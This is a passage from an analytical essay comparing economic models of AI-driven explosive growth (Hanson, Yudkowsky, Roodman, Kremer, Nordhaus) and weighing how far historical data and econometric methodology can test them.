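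Hanson then accepted that a model could reasonably let the speed of workers count differently in research than elsewhere. This concession was important because it lets an otherwise standard model include the main new term in Moore's Researchers. The strength of the effect is still in dispute.

In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson said that there is no general procedure for vetting but suggested several methods. One can test abstract claims on examples, check whether related concepts give consistent answers, or, if one concept is a special case of another, apply both and compare the results. One can apply the last check to Moore's Researchers because it is a special case of the idea production function, with β at zero and research input proportional to computing power. Economists know a good deal about how that function behaves with other values.

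A deeper problem with testing ideas nearby is that one can't test the effect of something that has never varied there, such as the speed of human thought. In the example of the hundred mechanisms, all of them would then pass the test, and the chance would stay at 5 percent. The lack of past support is therefore only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's theory, though this is no reason to believe it.

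Researchers can get partial information from things that do vary. They could compare a project that has twice the staff with one that has twice the time, or give engineers much faster design software and measure how much sooner they finish. Such experiments would test related parts of the theory, which is about as much as Hanson's rule can require.

On 8 December, in *True Sources of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky described what he thought separated his view from Hanson's. In Hanson's models, workers become cheaper and more numerous, but their inner workings do not matter. Yudkowsky wanted to examine those inner workings, where changes in speed or design might follow laws that economists had never needed. Economists' experience is of human economies, so it gives them no direct evidence about other kinds of minds. Someone in the exchange suggested consulting the economist Garett Jones. His opinion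 could have shown how a specialist reacts to the two models, but finding out how far data support them requires going through the equations.

### Three meanings of "vetted"

Hanson said he was asking for something less strict than verification, but "vetted" can still mean three different things. Economists may have used an equation often, fitted it to data, or fitted it to data in the range where the new model applies it.

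| Part of the model | Economists have used it | It fits past data | It fits data in the range needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson: output depends on labour, capital and computers | Yes | Roughly, for labour and capital | No |
| Hanson: one machine worker replaces one human in any job | Yes, as algebra | No economy has had such machines | No |
| Hanson: computer prices halve every two years | Yes | Roughly, for several decades | Not while machines do all the work |
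| Yudkowsky: computing speed grows exponentially in research time | Not in this form | Yes, but calendar time fits equally well | No |
| Yudkowsky: computing speed determines how fast researchers think | No | No researcher has run on a chip | No |

Frequent use helps reveal an equation's flaws. Many people have worked through the consequences of a standard production function, so they know which values make it unstable and which conclusions depend on odd assumptions. A new equation may contain a mistake that nobody has had time to find. Hanson's model clearly does better by this measure. However, frequent use tests only the equation, and an economist can apply a familiar equation to things that don't exist. A shopkeeper could correctly multiply price by quantity to predict his income from selling imaginary goods.

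Fitting data is more demanding, provided the data could have contradicted the equation. The learning-by-doing variant of Hanson's model does not meet this condition, because he chose its two exponents to reproduce two known facts. Different facts would have led to different exponents, just as one can draw a straight line through any two points. Yudkowsky's exponential law for chips fits many more observations, though a function of calendar time fits them just as well.

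Experience supports neither model in the range that matters, so a strict reading of the rule excludes both. A lenient reading, which counts only a model's past use, admits Hanson's and excludes Yudkowsky's, but it gives no reason to believe Hanson's prediction that output would double every 18 months. Yudkowsky was therefore right that the rule can't decide between the two predictions. Hanson still had a sound reason to start from the standard framework, because errors are easier to find there and other people can add a missing term.

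### Which assumption is crucial?

Two of the best-known standards economists use to judge assumptions concern realism rather than familiarity. Robert Solow began *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), the paper behind the standard model of capital accumulation, by observing that every theory makes assumptions that are not quite true. This does no harm if changing them hardly affects the results. He called an assumption crucial if the results are sensitive to it, and he required crucial assumptions to be reasonably realistic.

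One can find the crucial assumption in Hanson's model by changing the inputs to his growth formula. The table varies how fast computer prices fall once machines do all the work and keeps his other values.

| Computer prices halve every | Growth rate (continuous) | Output doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 45 percent | 18 months |
| 4 years | 25 percent | 2.8 years |
| 10 years | 12 percent | 5.6 years |
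| Never | 4.3 percent | 16 years |

If prices stopped falling on the day machines took over, growth would stay at its earlier rate of 4.3 percent. Machine workers would still help a little, because without them growth would drop to 2.9 percent when prices stopped falling. But nearly all of the acceleration depends on computers continuing to get cheaper at their historical rate. The assumption that machines can do every job also matters, but less. If they could take over only half of labour's role in production, output would double every four years.

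Prices may not keep falling at a constant rate. Physical limits could slow the fall, but it could also speed up. The industry kept up its past pace by hiring more researchers, and an economy whose machine workforce doubles every ten months could supply far more researchers than the industry ever employed. Judging the assumption of a constant rate requires modeling how research affects chips, the feedback that Yudkowsky said was missing from Hanson's main model.

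The crucial assumption in Moore's Researchers is that everything research needs speeds up along with the researchers. Without it, growth can become exponential or slower instead of hyperbolic, whereas the changes in the table affect only how fast an exponential curve rises. By Solow's standard, Yudkowsky's dramatic conclusion is therefore the more fragile of the two. But its weak point is the assumption that laboratories and factories speed up too, which Hanson's complaint about unfamiliar concepts doesn't identify.

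Milton Friedman took a different view in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that economists should judge a theory by whether it correctly predicts what it is meant to explain, and that unrealistic assumptions do not count against a theory that does. Friedman would not have minded that researchers cannot run on chips. But he would have wanted successful predictions, and neither model has made any about an economy of machine workers.

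Both models have implications that we could check earlier. If Hanson is right, wages in jobs that computers can do completely should fall towards the yearly cost of a computer that does the job, while people in complementary jobs earn more. Yudkowsky's model implies that chip designers will progress faster when machines do more of their thinking. A correct prediction would support the part of the model that produced it. For instance, falling wages in one occupation would be consistent with Hanson's account of competition but would give us very little evidence about growth of 45 percent.

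### Who has to prove what?

In December 2008, Yudkowsky did not believe that mathematics could predict the course of an AI's self-improvement in any detail. Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that all sides state their positions formally. Each side would write down how much additional ability an AI gets from investing its ability in further improvements, then say which possible laws for these returns it thinks history has ruled out. He called such laws microfoundations because they describe the underlying process instead of the overall trend.

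He used the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, to explain why this might help. A chain reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies down if k is below one and grows if k is above one. The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated that k would pass one between the 56th and 57th layers of his uranium pile. When he let the reaction run with k at 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons were delayed. If k had been 1.0006 without them, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Someone who had only watched the neutron count, without understanding the atoms, could not have known how close the pile was to this much faster growth.

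The example of Fermi's pile supports looking for mechanisms, but it also supports Hanson's rule. Fermi could extrapolate safely because he understood neutrons and uranium before he built the pile. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody understood in comparable detail how minds improve. He described three broad possibilities and used k as a metaphor for the returns.

If k is below one, self-improvement dies out. Suppose an AI gains ability equal to only the logarithm of the work it puts in, then adds that gain to its next effort. If it starts with 1,000 units of work, it gains 6.91 the first time and 6.915 the next, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. If k is slightly above one, growth resembles that of today's economy, perhaps at a higher speed. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. If k is well above one and new ability becomes available quickly,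 growth is explosive. Yudkowsky favoured this view. He argued that human evolution had not needed ten times as long for each successive improvement in the brain, and that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in faster or larger brains.

His proposal would make the disagreement much easier to examine, because a position that rules nothing out has no support from history. It would probably also show that history rules out less than either side hoped, since growth statistics alone can't even separate λ from β.

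In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) puts the burden of proof on defenders of the hypothesis, which holds that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this very unlikely before looking at the detailed arguments, so he thinks its defenders need unusually strong evidence. Showing that fast growth is possible, or that it happened for a while, isn't enough. For example, a well-known 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population and arrived at an infinite population in 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

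Thorstad makes the same criticism of an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, who claimed that more intelligent designers produce proportionally more intelligent machines. Chalmers supported this by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that the example comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns will remain high after many rounds of improvement.

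Thorstad gives several reasons to expect research productivity to fall. One is that good ideas get harder to find, because the easiest are found first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved medicines in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Thorstad argues that even a small decline in productivity becomes very large over many cycles. This is true, but research input may also grow. If β is 0.2, twenty doublings of computing power make the next doubling sixteen times as hard, while the number of machine researchers could have grown a millionfold. If β is 3, even that growth would not be enough, so Thorstad's argument depends on a measured value as much as Yudkowsky's does.

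Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If a tenth of a process cannot go any faster, the whole can become at most ten times as fast, however much the rest improves. In research, this limit rules out growth to infinity but still allows considerable acceleration, because chips that double every 18 months would at first double every 1.8 months. Even with a β of 0.2 and no further increase in research input, a thousandfold improvement would take only about three years. Thorstad also points out that a thousandfold increase in computing power is not a thousandfold increase in intelligence. He cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks.

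How strong this last objection is depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Players of chess and Go use Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 40 points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 26 percent a year. Thorstad invites defenders of the hypothesis to name a measure of intelligence that does grow exponentially. Odds of winning are one candidate, though a poor one, because they are a weak guide to the ability to design better machines. Until someone finds a better guide to that ability, it is unclear what it means to claim that intelligence grows explosively, or that it grows only linearly.

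How much evidence a model needs also depends on what its author concludes from it. Thorstad separates the claim he criticizes from weaker economic claims, which he calls contentious but worth serious consideration. Hanson's model makes a weaker claim of this kind, since its machines are no more intelligent than people. The uploads in Moore's Researchers are also no more intelligent than people. A claim about that model's first two doublings needs far less support than a claim about its last twenty.

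## Which facts about past growth can test a growth model?

Economists have fairly good figures for output in rich countries over the last two centuries. For earlier times, they have rough estimates of population and even rougher ones of income. The good figures show nearly steady growth, while the rough ones suggest that growth has sped up enormously since people began to farm. A model can match one record and conflict with the other.

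### Steady growth in rich countries

In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed several regularities that a theory of growth ought to explain. Output per worker and capital per worker both grow at fairly constant rates. The ratio of capital to output, the return on capital, and the shares of income going to workers and to owners of capital all stay roughly level. Kaldor added that growth rates differ widely between countries.

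The United States is the usual example of steady growth. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) estimates that US income per head has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820. The more familiar figure of about 2 percent covers the period since the late nineteenth century. In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Jones (1995) imagined an economist in 1929 who draws a trend line through US income per head from 1880 onwards and extends it to 1987. Although the years after 1929 brought the Depression, a world war and the first computers, the forecast would have been off by only about 5 percent, an error of less than a tenth of a percentage point in the yearly growth rate.

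This is strong evidence against any model in which a rich country's growth rate rises quickly with its own income. At 1.7 percent a year, income per head grows 29-fold in two centuries. If the growth rate had risen in proportion to just the square root of income, it would now be more than five times as high as in 1820.

Kaldor's regularities support the standard model less than one might expect. Roodman points out that Solow and Trevor Swan built it in the 1950s to explain the stable growth of the preceding decades. Their model produces steady growth because they assumed that labour and technology grow at constant rates set outside the model. If every input depends on output instead, the same kind of model almost never produces it.

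Hanson's machine-labour model also matches most of Kaldor's list, but only until machines can compete with people. After that, human workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. Kaldor's regularities therefore test only the model's account of the earlier period, which nobody disputed.

### A theory that failed its test

Around 1990, Paul Romer and other economists built models in which paid research produces better technology. These models correspond to β = 0 in the idea production function, so they predict that a country with twice as many researchers grows twice as fast forever.

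Jones compared this prediction with the record. Since the early 1950s, the number of US scientists and engineers working in research and development had grown more than fivefold, but the growth rate of output per person showed no upward trend. According to the theory, growth should have risen from 2 percent to 10 percent. The test was demanding because the theory linked two quantities that statisticians measure separately, and no choice of α could make it fit the data. Changing α multiplies the predicted growth rate in every year by the same factor, so the prediction still rises fivefold.

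In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) repaired the theory by setting β above zero, so that research gets harder as technology advances. In the long run, technology then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers, which ultimately depends on population growth. A larger research effort makes a country richer but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate.

According to Jones (2002), the share of US workers who were scientists and engineers in research tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than three quarters of a percent. In the older theory, tripling this share permanently triples the growth rate. In the repaired theory, with λ/β at one third, it eventually raises the level of technology by 44 percent, and growth then returns to its old rate.

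Other economists repaired the model differently, by assuming that the number of products rises with population, which spreads researchers over more products. If research per product stays level, so does growth, and β can remain at zero. Both repairs account for the flat growth rates since 1950, but they imply different effects from machines. Suppose that machines cause a one-time, permanent hundredfold increase in research input. In Jones's version, technology ends up 4.6 times as high as it would otherwise have been, and the growth rate falls back. If research is spread over products, growth is permanently faster unless the number of products also rises a hundredfold.

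Jones's test refuted a family of models but didn't establish which model should replace them. It also has little bearing on a feedback loop between technology and research, because the number of researchers in a rich country doesn't rise automatically when technology improves. In the distant past, better technology probably did lead to more people.

### When better technology meant more people

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) built a model on two assumptions. The first is that everyone can use an idea at once, so more people produce more ideas for all. The second is that technology limited population before modern times, because people had more surviving children whenever there was more food.

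Suppose output is A × P^(2/3), where A is technology, P is population, and the amount of land is fixed. Output per person is then A/P^(1/3). If technology doubles, people are better off at first, but the population grows until income per person is back at subsistence. The population is then eight times as large, since the cube root of 8 is 2. In general, P rises with the cube of A, so population grows three times as fast as technology. If the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people who might have ideas, the growth rate of population is proportional to its level, and population growth is hyperbolic.

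Growth can remain hyperbolic even with diminishing returns to research. If research input equals P, which rises with A³, the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(3−β), so growth is hyperbolic as long as β is below 3. This condition is much looser than the one for machines that take over research alone, which requires β below 1. However, Bloom and colleagues' data imply a β of about 3 for the modern US economy. If the same value held in the past, growth would have been only exponential.

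Kremer tested the prediction with population estimates that go back a million years. He regressed the growth rate between successive estimates on the level of population. According to Roodman, Kremer's data up to 1960 gave an exponent of 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. A growth rate exactly proportional to population would give an exponent of 1, and exponential growth would give zero. Around 1960, world population growth began to slow as birth rates fell, and by 2020 it was about 1 percent a year.

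Kremer's other test compares isolated populations and doesn't depend on a curve. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* recounts that he treated the end of the last ice age, some 12,000 years ago, as a natural experiment in which rising seas cut several populations off from one another. By 1500 the largest region, the Old World, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, where the Aztecs and Maya had agriculture, cities and elaborate calendars. Australia had hunters and gatherers, and Tasmania lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. Collins's *More people, more ideas* quotes a passage in which Kremer adds tiny Flinders Island, whose inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

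If technology were unrelated to size, the ranking of five regions by technology would match their ranking by size only once in 120 cases. Land area is also a useful cause to test because technology didn't determine it. But larger regions differed in other ways that help technology, such as having more species worth domesticating. The comparison supports the claim that more people lead to more technology, at least among isolated societies. It can't show whether growth was hyperbolic, because a weak effect of population would produce the same ranking as a strong one.

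### A few separate modes of growth

Instead of a single accelerating process, many historians see a few distinct eras. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, turned this view into a model, which he revised in 2000. He treated world output as a sum of exponential terms that grow at different rates. A fast-growing term can be negligible for a very long time before it overtakes the others. He obtained these values:

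| Mode | Doubling time | Largest term since |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| No obvious interpretation | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

The four exponentials had an average error of 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. Much of this advantage comes from the flexibility of having eight adjustable numbers rather than the three of a simple hyperbola.

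In a more informative test, Hanson fitted the model to the data up to 1900 and used it to forecast growth over the next hundred years. It predicted that output would rise by a factor of 35, and the actual factor was 37. This is impressive for a century-long forecast, though Hanson had chosen to use four terms after seeing the whole record.

He still preferred another version with three modes and two extra numbers that control how abruptly one mode gives way to the next. It fits slightly better and leaves out the unexplained 58-year mode, but from the data up to 1900 it predicted only a factor of 22. In this version, industry has a doubling time of 6.3 years and doesn't become larger than farming until 2020, when the formula implies that world output doubles about every 12.5 years. By Roodman's figures, world output actually took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. So the preferred version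 did badly on this point, and the sum of four exponentials came closer, with a doubling time of about 15 years.

The sum can't be literally true over long periods. If industry has always doubled every 15 years and became the largest term in 1903, then in 903 its output was less than a billionth of what one person produces. Roodman objects that the sum implies the dynamics behind every later revolution were already at work in our ape-like ancestors. Hanson suggests a more sensible interpretation, in which a new mode can't begin until the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology.

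What the modes imply for the future depends on the version. In the three-mode version, farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If the next jump were of similar size, the economy would double every week or two. With the sum of four exponentials, the same reasoning gives doubling times between about two and a half weeks and four years. Hanson added that his timing estimates seemed less reliable than his growth rates, and the two versions do give very different dates. In the sum of exponentials, another mode might arrive in 2032, 2066 or 2162, depending on which past mode it resembles. (A fourth comparison gives 1963, which has passed without one.)

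### One curve with random shocks

History is full of plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and Roodman wanted a hyperbolic model that allowed for them. In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

Y is world output, and the constant s measures how productively the economy reinvests. B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. The constant δ is usually negative and represents losses such as machines that wear out or skills that people forget. Because growth depends on the level of output, a shock also affects all later output. For example, a plague can delay inventions for many centuries.

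Roodman fitted the equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, predicting each figure from the one before. His preferred value of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate rises by about 46 percent each time output doubles. Output goes to infinity by 2047 in half the simulated histories that start from its 2019 level. The calculated chance that it never does is about 10^(−69).

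That number is a valid probability only if the equation is exactly right, and Roodman doesn't believe it is. He regards the infinity it predicts as a sign that the model leaves out something that will become important. When he added natural resources that production uses up to the model, a simulated economy accelerated for a while and then collapsed. He therefore takes the result as evidence that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

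The fit is least convincing for recent decades. For each date, Roodman calculated where actual output lay within the range predicted from earlier data. It was repeatedly near the top during the first century of the Industrial Revolution, and it has been near the bottom since 1960. Such long runs would be unlikely if the shocks were independent, as the model assumes. *Hyperbolic growth*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, lists doubling times that show the same slowdown. The doubling of world output that ended in the year 1000 took 1,000 years, the next took 600, and the one that ended in 1975 took only 15. With B at 0.55, the doubling after that should have taken about ten years, but it took twenty.

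Roodman's median date for the explosion moved later when he added recent data. It was 2031 when he used his series only up to 2000, and 2047 with nineteen more years of data, so the explosion came only about three years closer in that time. Errors in the ancient figures matter less. When he shifted all of them up or down according to their estimated uncertainty, the median stayed between 2043 and 2050. But when he added three estimates from before 10,000 BC, humanity had a 98 percent chance of never taking off in one version of the fit.

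Roodman's theoretical argument may matter more than the date. Suppose people, machines and education all grow in step with output and have a combined exponent of 0.9, with the remaining 0.1 for fixed natural resources. Output is then proportional to A^10, so a 7 percent improvement in technology eventually doubles it. If society also spends a constant share of output on research, growth accelerates for any β below 10. Roodman estimates from Bloom and colleagues' data that β is about 4 when research is measured by spending, so growth can accelerate even though ideas get harder to find.

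The argument depends heavily on the exponent for natural resources. If it is one third instead of a tenth, output is proportional only to A^3, and a β of 4 is enough to stop the acceleration. The argument also assumes that higher output leads to more people, which is no longer true in rich countries.

### How much do the ancient figures tell us?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, asked whether growth had been accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. He didn't dispute that growth sped up in the centuries around it, but he found almost nothing to suggest that this continued an older trend. He thought a single transition from slow to fast growth explained the evidence at least as well.

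His main complaint was about the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Several apparently separate results also rely on the same data. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found faster-than-exponential growth in both population and output and extrapolated it to a singularity around 2052. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise found growth rates that rise roughly in line with the size of the economy. But both, like Hanson and Christiano, used a series by the economist Brad DeLong, who calculated early output from population estimates. If those estimates are wrong, all of these fits are wrong in the same way.

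Using population figures up to 1700, Garfinkel estimated that the exponent Kremer had put at about 1 lies between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. This range excludes Kremer's value but includes 0, which corresponds to exponential growth, and its upper end is close to Roodman's 0.55. The data from before industrialization are therefore too weak to distinguish exponential from faster-than-exponential growth.

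Replying in the comments on Garfinkel's essay, Christiano showed that the evidence for accelerating growth before 1700 depends heavily on the estimated population in the year 1. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate for the previous ten thousand years, it would have grown 13,000-fold over that earlier period. With some 200 million people alive in the year 1, there would have been only about 15,000 at the start, far fewer than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up at some point before 1700. But if the population in the year 1 was larger than the usual estimate and merely doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase over the previous ten thousand years, which is quite plausible, and the evidence of acceleration disappears. Roodman cites a database that puts the uncertainty in the population for the year 1 at 75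 percent in either direction.

Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were probably too poor to use. He thought this removed one data point supporting continuous acceleration but gave no good reason to switch to Hanson's modes. A model with three exponentials has more parameters, so it should fit better even if it is false. He also argued that growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, when the data are better, and that separate exponentials describe this period badly.

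Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries would produce the same acceleration after 1500. He also pointed to a one-off cause, the potatoes and maize from the Americas that allowed the population of Europe and Asia to grow. This reply seems right. But because both views predict rapid acceleration after 1500, only the earlier figures could distinguish between them, and both men distrust those figures.

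Garfinkel thought foragers, farmers and industrial societies differed so much that they probably grew in different ways. Farmers could accumulate draft animals and cleared land, for example, while foragers who kept moving could not. Modern societies have fossil fuels, fast transport and organized research. Christiano objected that a long list of causes makes a sudden jump less likely, because there is no reason for so many things to change together. Garfinkel answered that historians believe they did change together. In an example he took from the economic historian Robert Allen, expanding trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines profitable, and cheap coal powered them.

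In the end, Garfinkel considered the two accounts about equally plausible. Christiano said he used economic history only to conclude that an acceleration might or might not come soon. They therefore disagreed less in practice than the length of their exchange suggests.

### Looking for early signs

One can look for changes that should come shortly before a growth explosion, instead of extrapolating a long curve. The economist William Nordhaus did this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. In his model, growth takes off if computers and the information they process can easily replace other inputs. Early signs of the takeoff should then appear in ordinary economic statistics.

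*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes six of his empirical tests. The table gives the direction of change he expected and what he found.

| Before a singularity | Nordhaus's finding |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100 percent | The share was rising, but slowly |
| Prices of capital goods fall faster and faster | They did not |
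| Capital grows relative to output | It did not |
| Computers, software and similar assets come to dominate the capital stock | Their share was rising, but slowly |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |

Two indicators moved in the expected direction, as Futurism also reported. Even for these, Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was unlikely before 2100. A slow rise leads to a late date. For example, if capital's share starts at one third and gains half a percentage point a year, it takes more than 130 years to reach 100 percent.

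Nordhaus's tests are evidence against the idea that computers had already started a smooth acceleration in growth when he wrote. They are much weaker evidence against a change that begins once machines reach a certain ability. In the simplest version of Hanson's machine-labour model, growth is a steady 4.3 percent until machines become worth employing, and none of the indicators would show the change in advance. The wage test is also specific to Nordhaus's model. In Hanson's model, wages fall after machines start to compete with workers, so slower wage growth would not be evidence against it.

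Even a gradual change may become visible very late. Hanson imagined a new growth mode that doubles output every 2.3 weeks and first becomes noticeable in 2041. In the year before, it raises the world's growth rate by less than 0.4 percent of its usual value, too little for statisticians to detect. Within six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. A slower example is an automated sector that starts at a thousandth of the economy, doubles every year, and takes about seven years to reach a tenth. For most of that time, its effect on total growth would be hard to tell from an ordinary good year.

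Someone who expects such a change should therefore watch the growing sector as well as the national total. The sector would be visible early if Hanson is right that new growth modes exist on a small scale long before they dominate. He noted that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double.

### Opposite forecasts from the same past

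The forecast depends heavily on which of the two records is used. Roodman describes a reasonable conventional forecast, in which population growth slows, poorer countries finish catching up, and world growth settles at 2.5 percent a year or less. At 2.5 percent, output in 2047 would be twice what it was in 2019, whereas in half the histories simulated with his own equation, output becomes infinite by 2047.

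Recent data are better and come from an economy more like today's, so they deserve more weight in forecasts of the next few years. But they don't show why growth has been steady, so projecting them much further is risky. If the cause is population growth, as Jones's repaired theory implies, growth should eventually slow as population levels off. Roodman notes that US population growth has already fallen from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, with no matching fall in the growth of income per head. The rising share of workers in research may have made up the difference. That share can't keep rising forever, so the steady record could be consistent with a future slowdown.

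Holden Karnofsky, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, argued that Garfinkel's objections, if correct, would weaken the case for explosive growth only somewhat. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, he pointed out that a history of separate growth modes also contains large accelerations, and that Hanson extrapolated from them to project a dramatic change within about a century. This is a good reply to the claim that growth has always been constant, but it doesn't make another jump likely, because past transitions can't show whether faster modes remain to be found.

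We also can't infer much about the timing or speed of another transition from the three that Hanson counts, which are the arrival of humans, farming and industry. If another transition comes and its size is a random draw from the same distribution as the other three, it has only an even chance of falling between the smallest and the largest of them, and a one-in-four chance of exceeding them all. With only two comparable cases, the chance that the next falls between them drops to one in three. Two may be the fairer count, because measuring the jump to humans requires comparing economic growth with the growth of animal brains, and Hanson acknowledged that these are not directly comparable.

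One model can fit both the premodern and modern records without assuming unexplained jumps. Before modern times, better technology fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth could accelerate. In rich countries this loop broke when families became smaller as incomes rose, leaving growth that is steady or will gradually slow. Machines that do research would restore the loop. This account is attractive because it uses familiar equations and explains why the two periods differ. But the evidence for its account of premodern growth is a poor record of ancient populations, and nothing in either record tests its claim about machines.

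## How have economic models done in conditions nobody had observed?

Economists often have to forecast the effects of something that has never existed, such as a new tax or railway. Since the 1940s they have had a theory of which models can be used in conditions their data don't cover. They have also checked a few of their forecasts against what happened.

### Relations that survive a change

In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo used the example of a car to explain why simple relations that fit past data well so often break down on new data. On a flat, dry road, a driver can measure very accurately how the car's top speed depends on the position of the accelerator pedal. This relation is good enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it may fail as soon as any working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics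 that describe individual parts hold whatever happens to the other parts. Borrowing a term from his colleague Ragnar Frisch, Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the extent that it survives changes elsewhere in the system.

He also gave an economic example. Suppose prices rise whenever banks lend more than savers deposit. A higher interest rate discourages borrowing and encourages saving, so it holds prices down. But suppose the banks also habitually raise the rate whenever lending exceeds deposits. Interest rates and prices will then rise together in the statistics, and a reader may conclude that higher rates push prices up. A bank that acted on this conclusion would get the opposite result. The pattern exists only because of the banks' habit, so its long persistence is no evidence of what would happen if they gave the habit up. Moore's Law could be equally fragile if machines took over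 the research.

Haavelmo also distinguished a factor's potential influence, the effect it would have if it changed, from its factual influence, the effect it had in a particular set of data. A factor that never varied has no factual influence, however large its potential influence. The speed of human thought is an extreme case of such a factor. Haavelmo warned that economists who simplify a theory to match their data may throw away the element that would have explained a later break.

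No calculation can show which relations are autonomous. Two equations may have the same form and fit the same data, although only one will still hold when conditions change. Haavelmo thought finding the autonomous one took intuition and factual knowledge, and he called it an art. His theory is therefore more useful for explaining why a model failed than for choosing a model beforehand.

Some economists have used "autonomous" in a weaker sense. In a discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, one speaker credits Tjalling Koopmans with the idea that a relation is autonomous if it can be taken out of one model and inserted in another. Hanson's production function easily passes that test, but Haavelmo's test is harder because the function would also have to stay true when machines do the work.

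### How much does a forecaster need to know?

Economists call a model structural if it describes the behaviour behind the data and should therefore hold when circumstances change. Such models are hard to build. In *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* (1953), Jacob Marschak asked what a person needs to know to make a particular decision, and showed that a forecaster can sometimes do without a structural model.

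He used the example of a monopolist who pays a tax on each unit sold. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the firm can sell q units at a price of 100 − q, has no other costs, and has always paid a tax of 20 per unit. If the tax stays the same, the firm needs no theory. It can try different outputs, record the profits, and find that 40 units earn the most, 1,600. If the government doubles the tax for the first time, 40 units is no longer the best output. But the firm can find the new best output without knowing its customers' demand curve. It subtracts the extra tax, 20 × q, from every recorded profit and finds that 30 units now earn the most, 900.

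To forecast its revenue from the doubled tax, the government also has to know that the firm will cut its output from 40 units to 30, which depends on both customers' demand and the firm's aim of earning as much as possible. How much structure a forecast requires therefore depends on what changes and what the forecaster wants to know. A trend line is enough to forecast whether chips will get cheaper next year. But if the researchers themselves change, the forecaster needs at least the part of the structure that connects researchers to progress.

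In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that people change their expectations and behaviour when policy changes, so a relation estimated under the old policy may not hold under the new one. The standard example is inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is 5 percent when inflation is what people expect, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation. If people expect 2 percent inflation and it varies between 0 and 4, unemployment varies between 6 and 4 percent. A government might extrapolate from this relation and aim for 6 percent inflation to bring unemployment down to 3. Once people expect 6 percent inflation, unemployment returns to 5 percent while inflation stays at 6.

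*The Lucas Critique Revisited* (Uneasy Money, 2013) points out that Lucas acknowledged his main point was not entirely original, and Haavelmo's banks illustrate much of it. Growth models can have the same weakness. A model that fixes the share of income people save could go badly wrong if the return on savings rose from 5 to 46 percent a year, as in Hanson's example, because people would be unlikely to keep saving the same share.

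James Heckman studied how to forecast the effects of policies that have never been tried. In *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (1999), he counted the definition of causal parameters among the main achievements of twentieth-century econometrics. A causal parameter measures how much an outcome changes when one cause changes and the others stay fixed. In later work with Edward Vytlacil, he separated three tasks that need different amounts of knowledge. An economist who evaluates a school grant in the villages that received it only needs to compare them with similar villages that did not. To forecast the effect of the same grant in a city, the economist must also know how city families differ from village families. If nobody has ever paid such a grant, the economist has to connect it to something that has already varied, such as family income or children's wages. Models of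 machine intelligence attempt the third task, but most of the evidence for growth models comes from the first.

### A railway nobody had ridden

The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway around San Francisco, opened in stages from 1972. The economist Daniel McFadden set out to forecast its ridership before it was fully running. He recalls in Access Magazine that his team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973 and interviewed them again in 1975. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of all trips to work.

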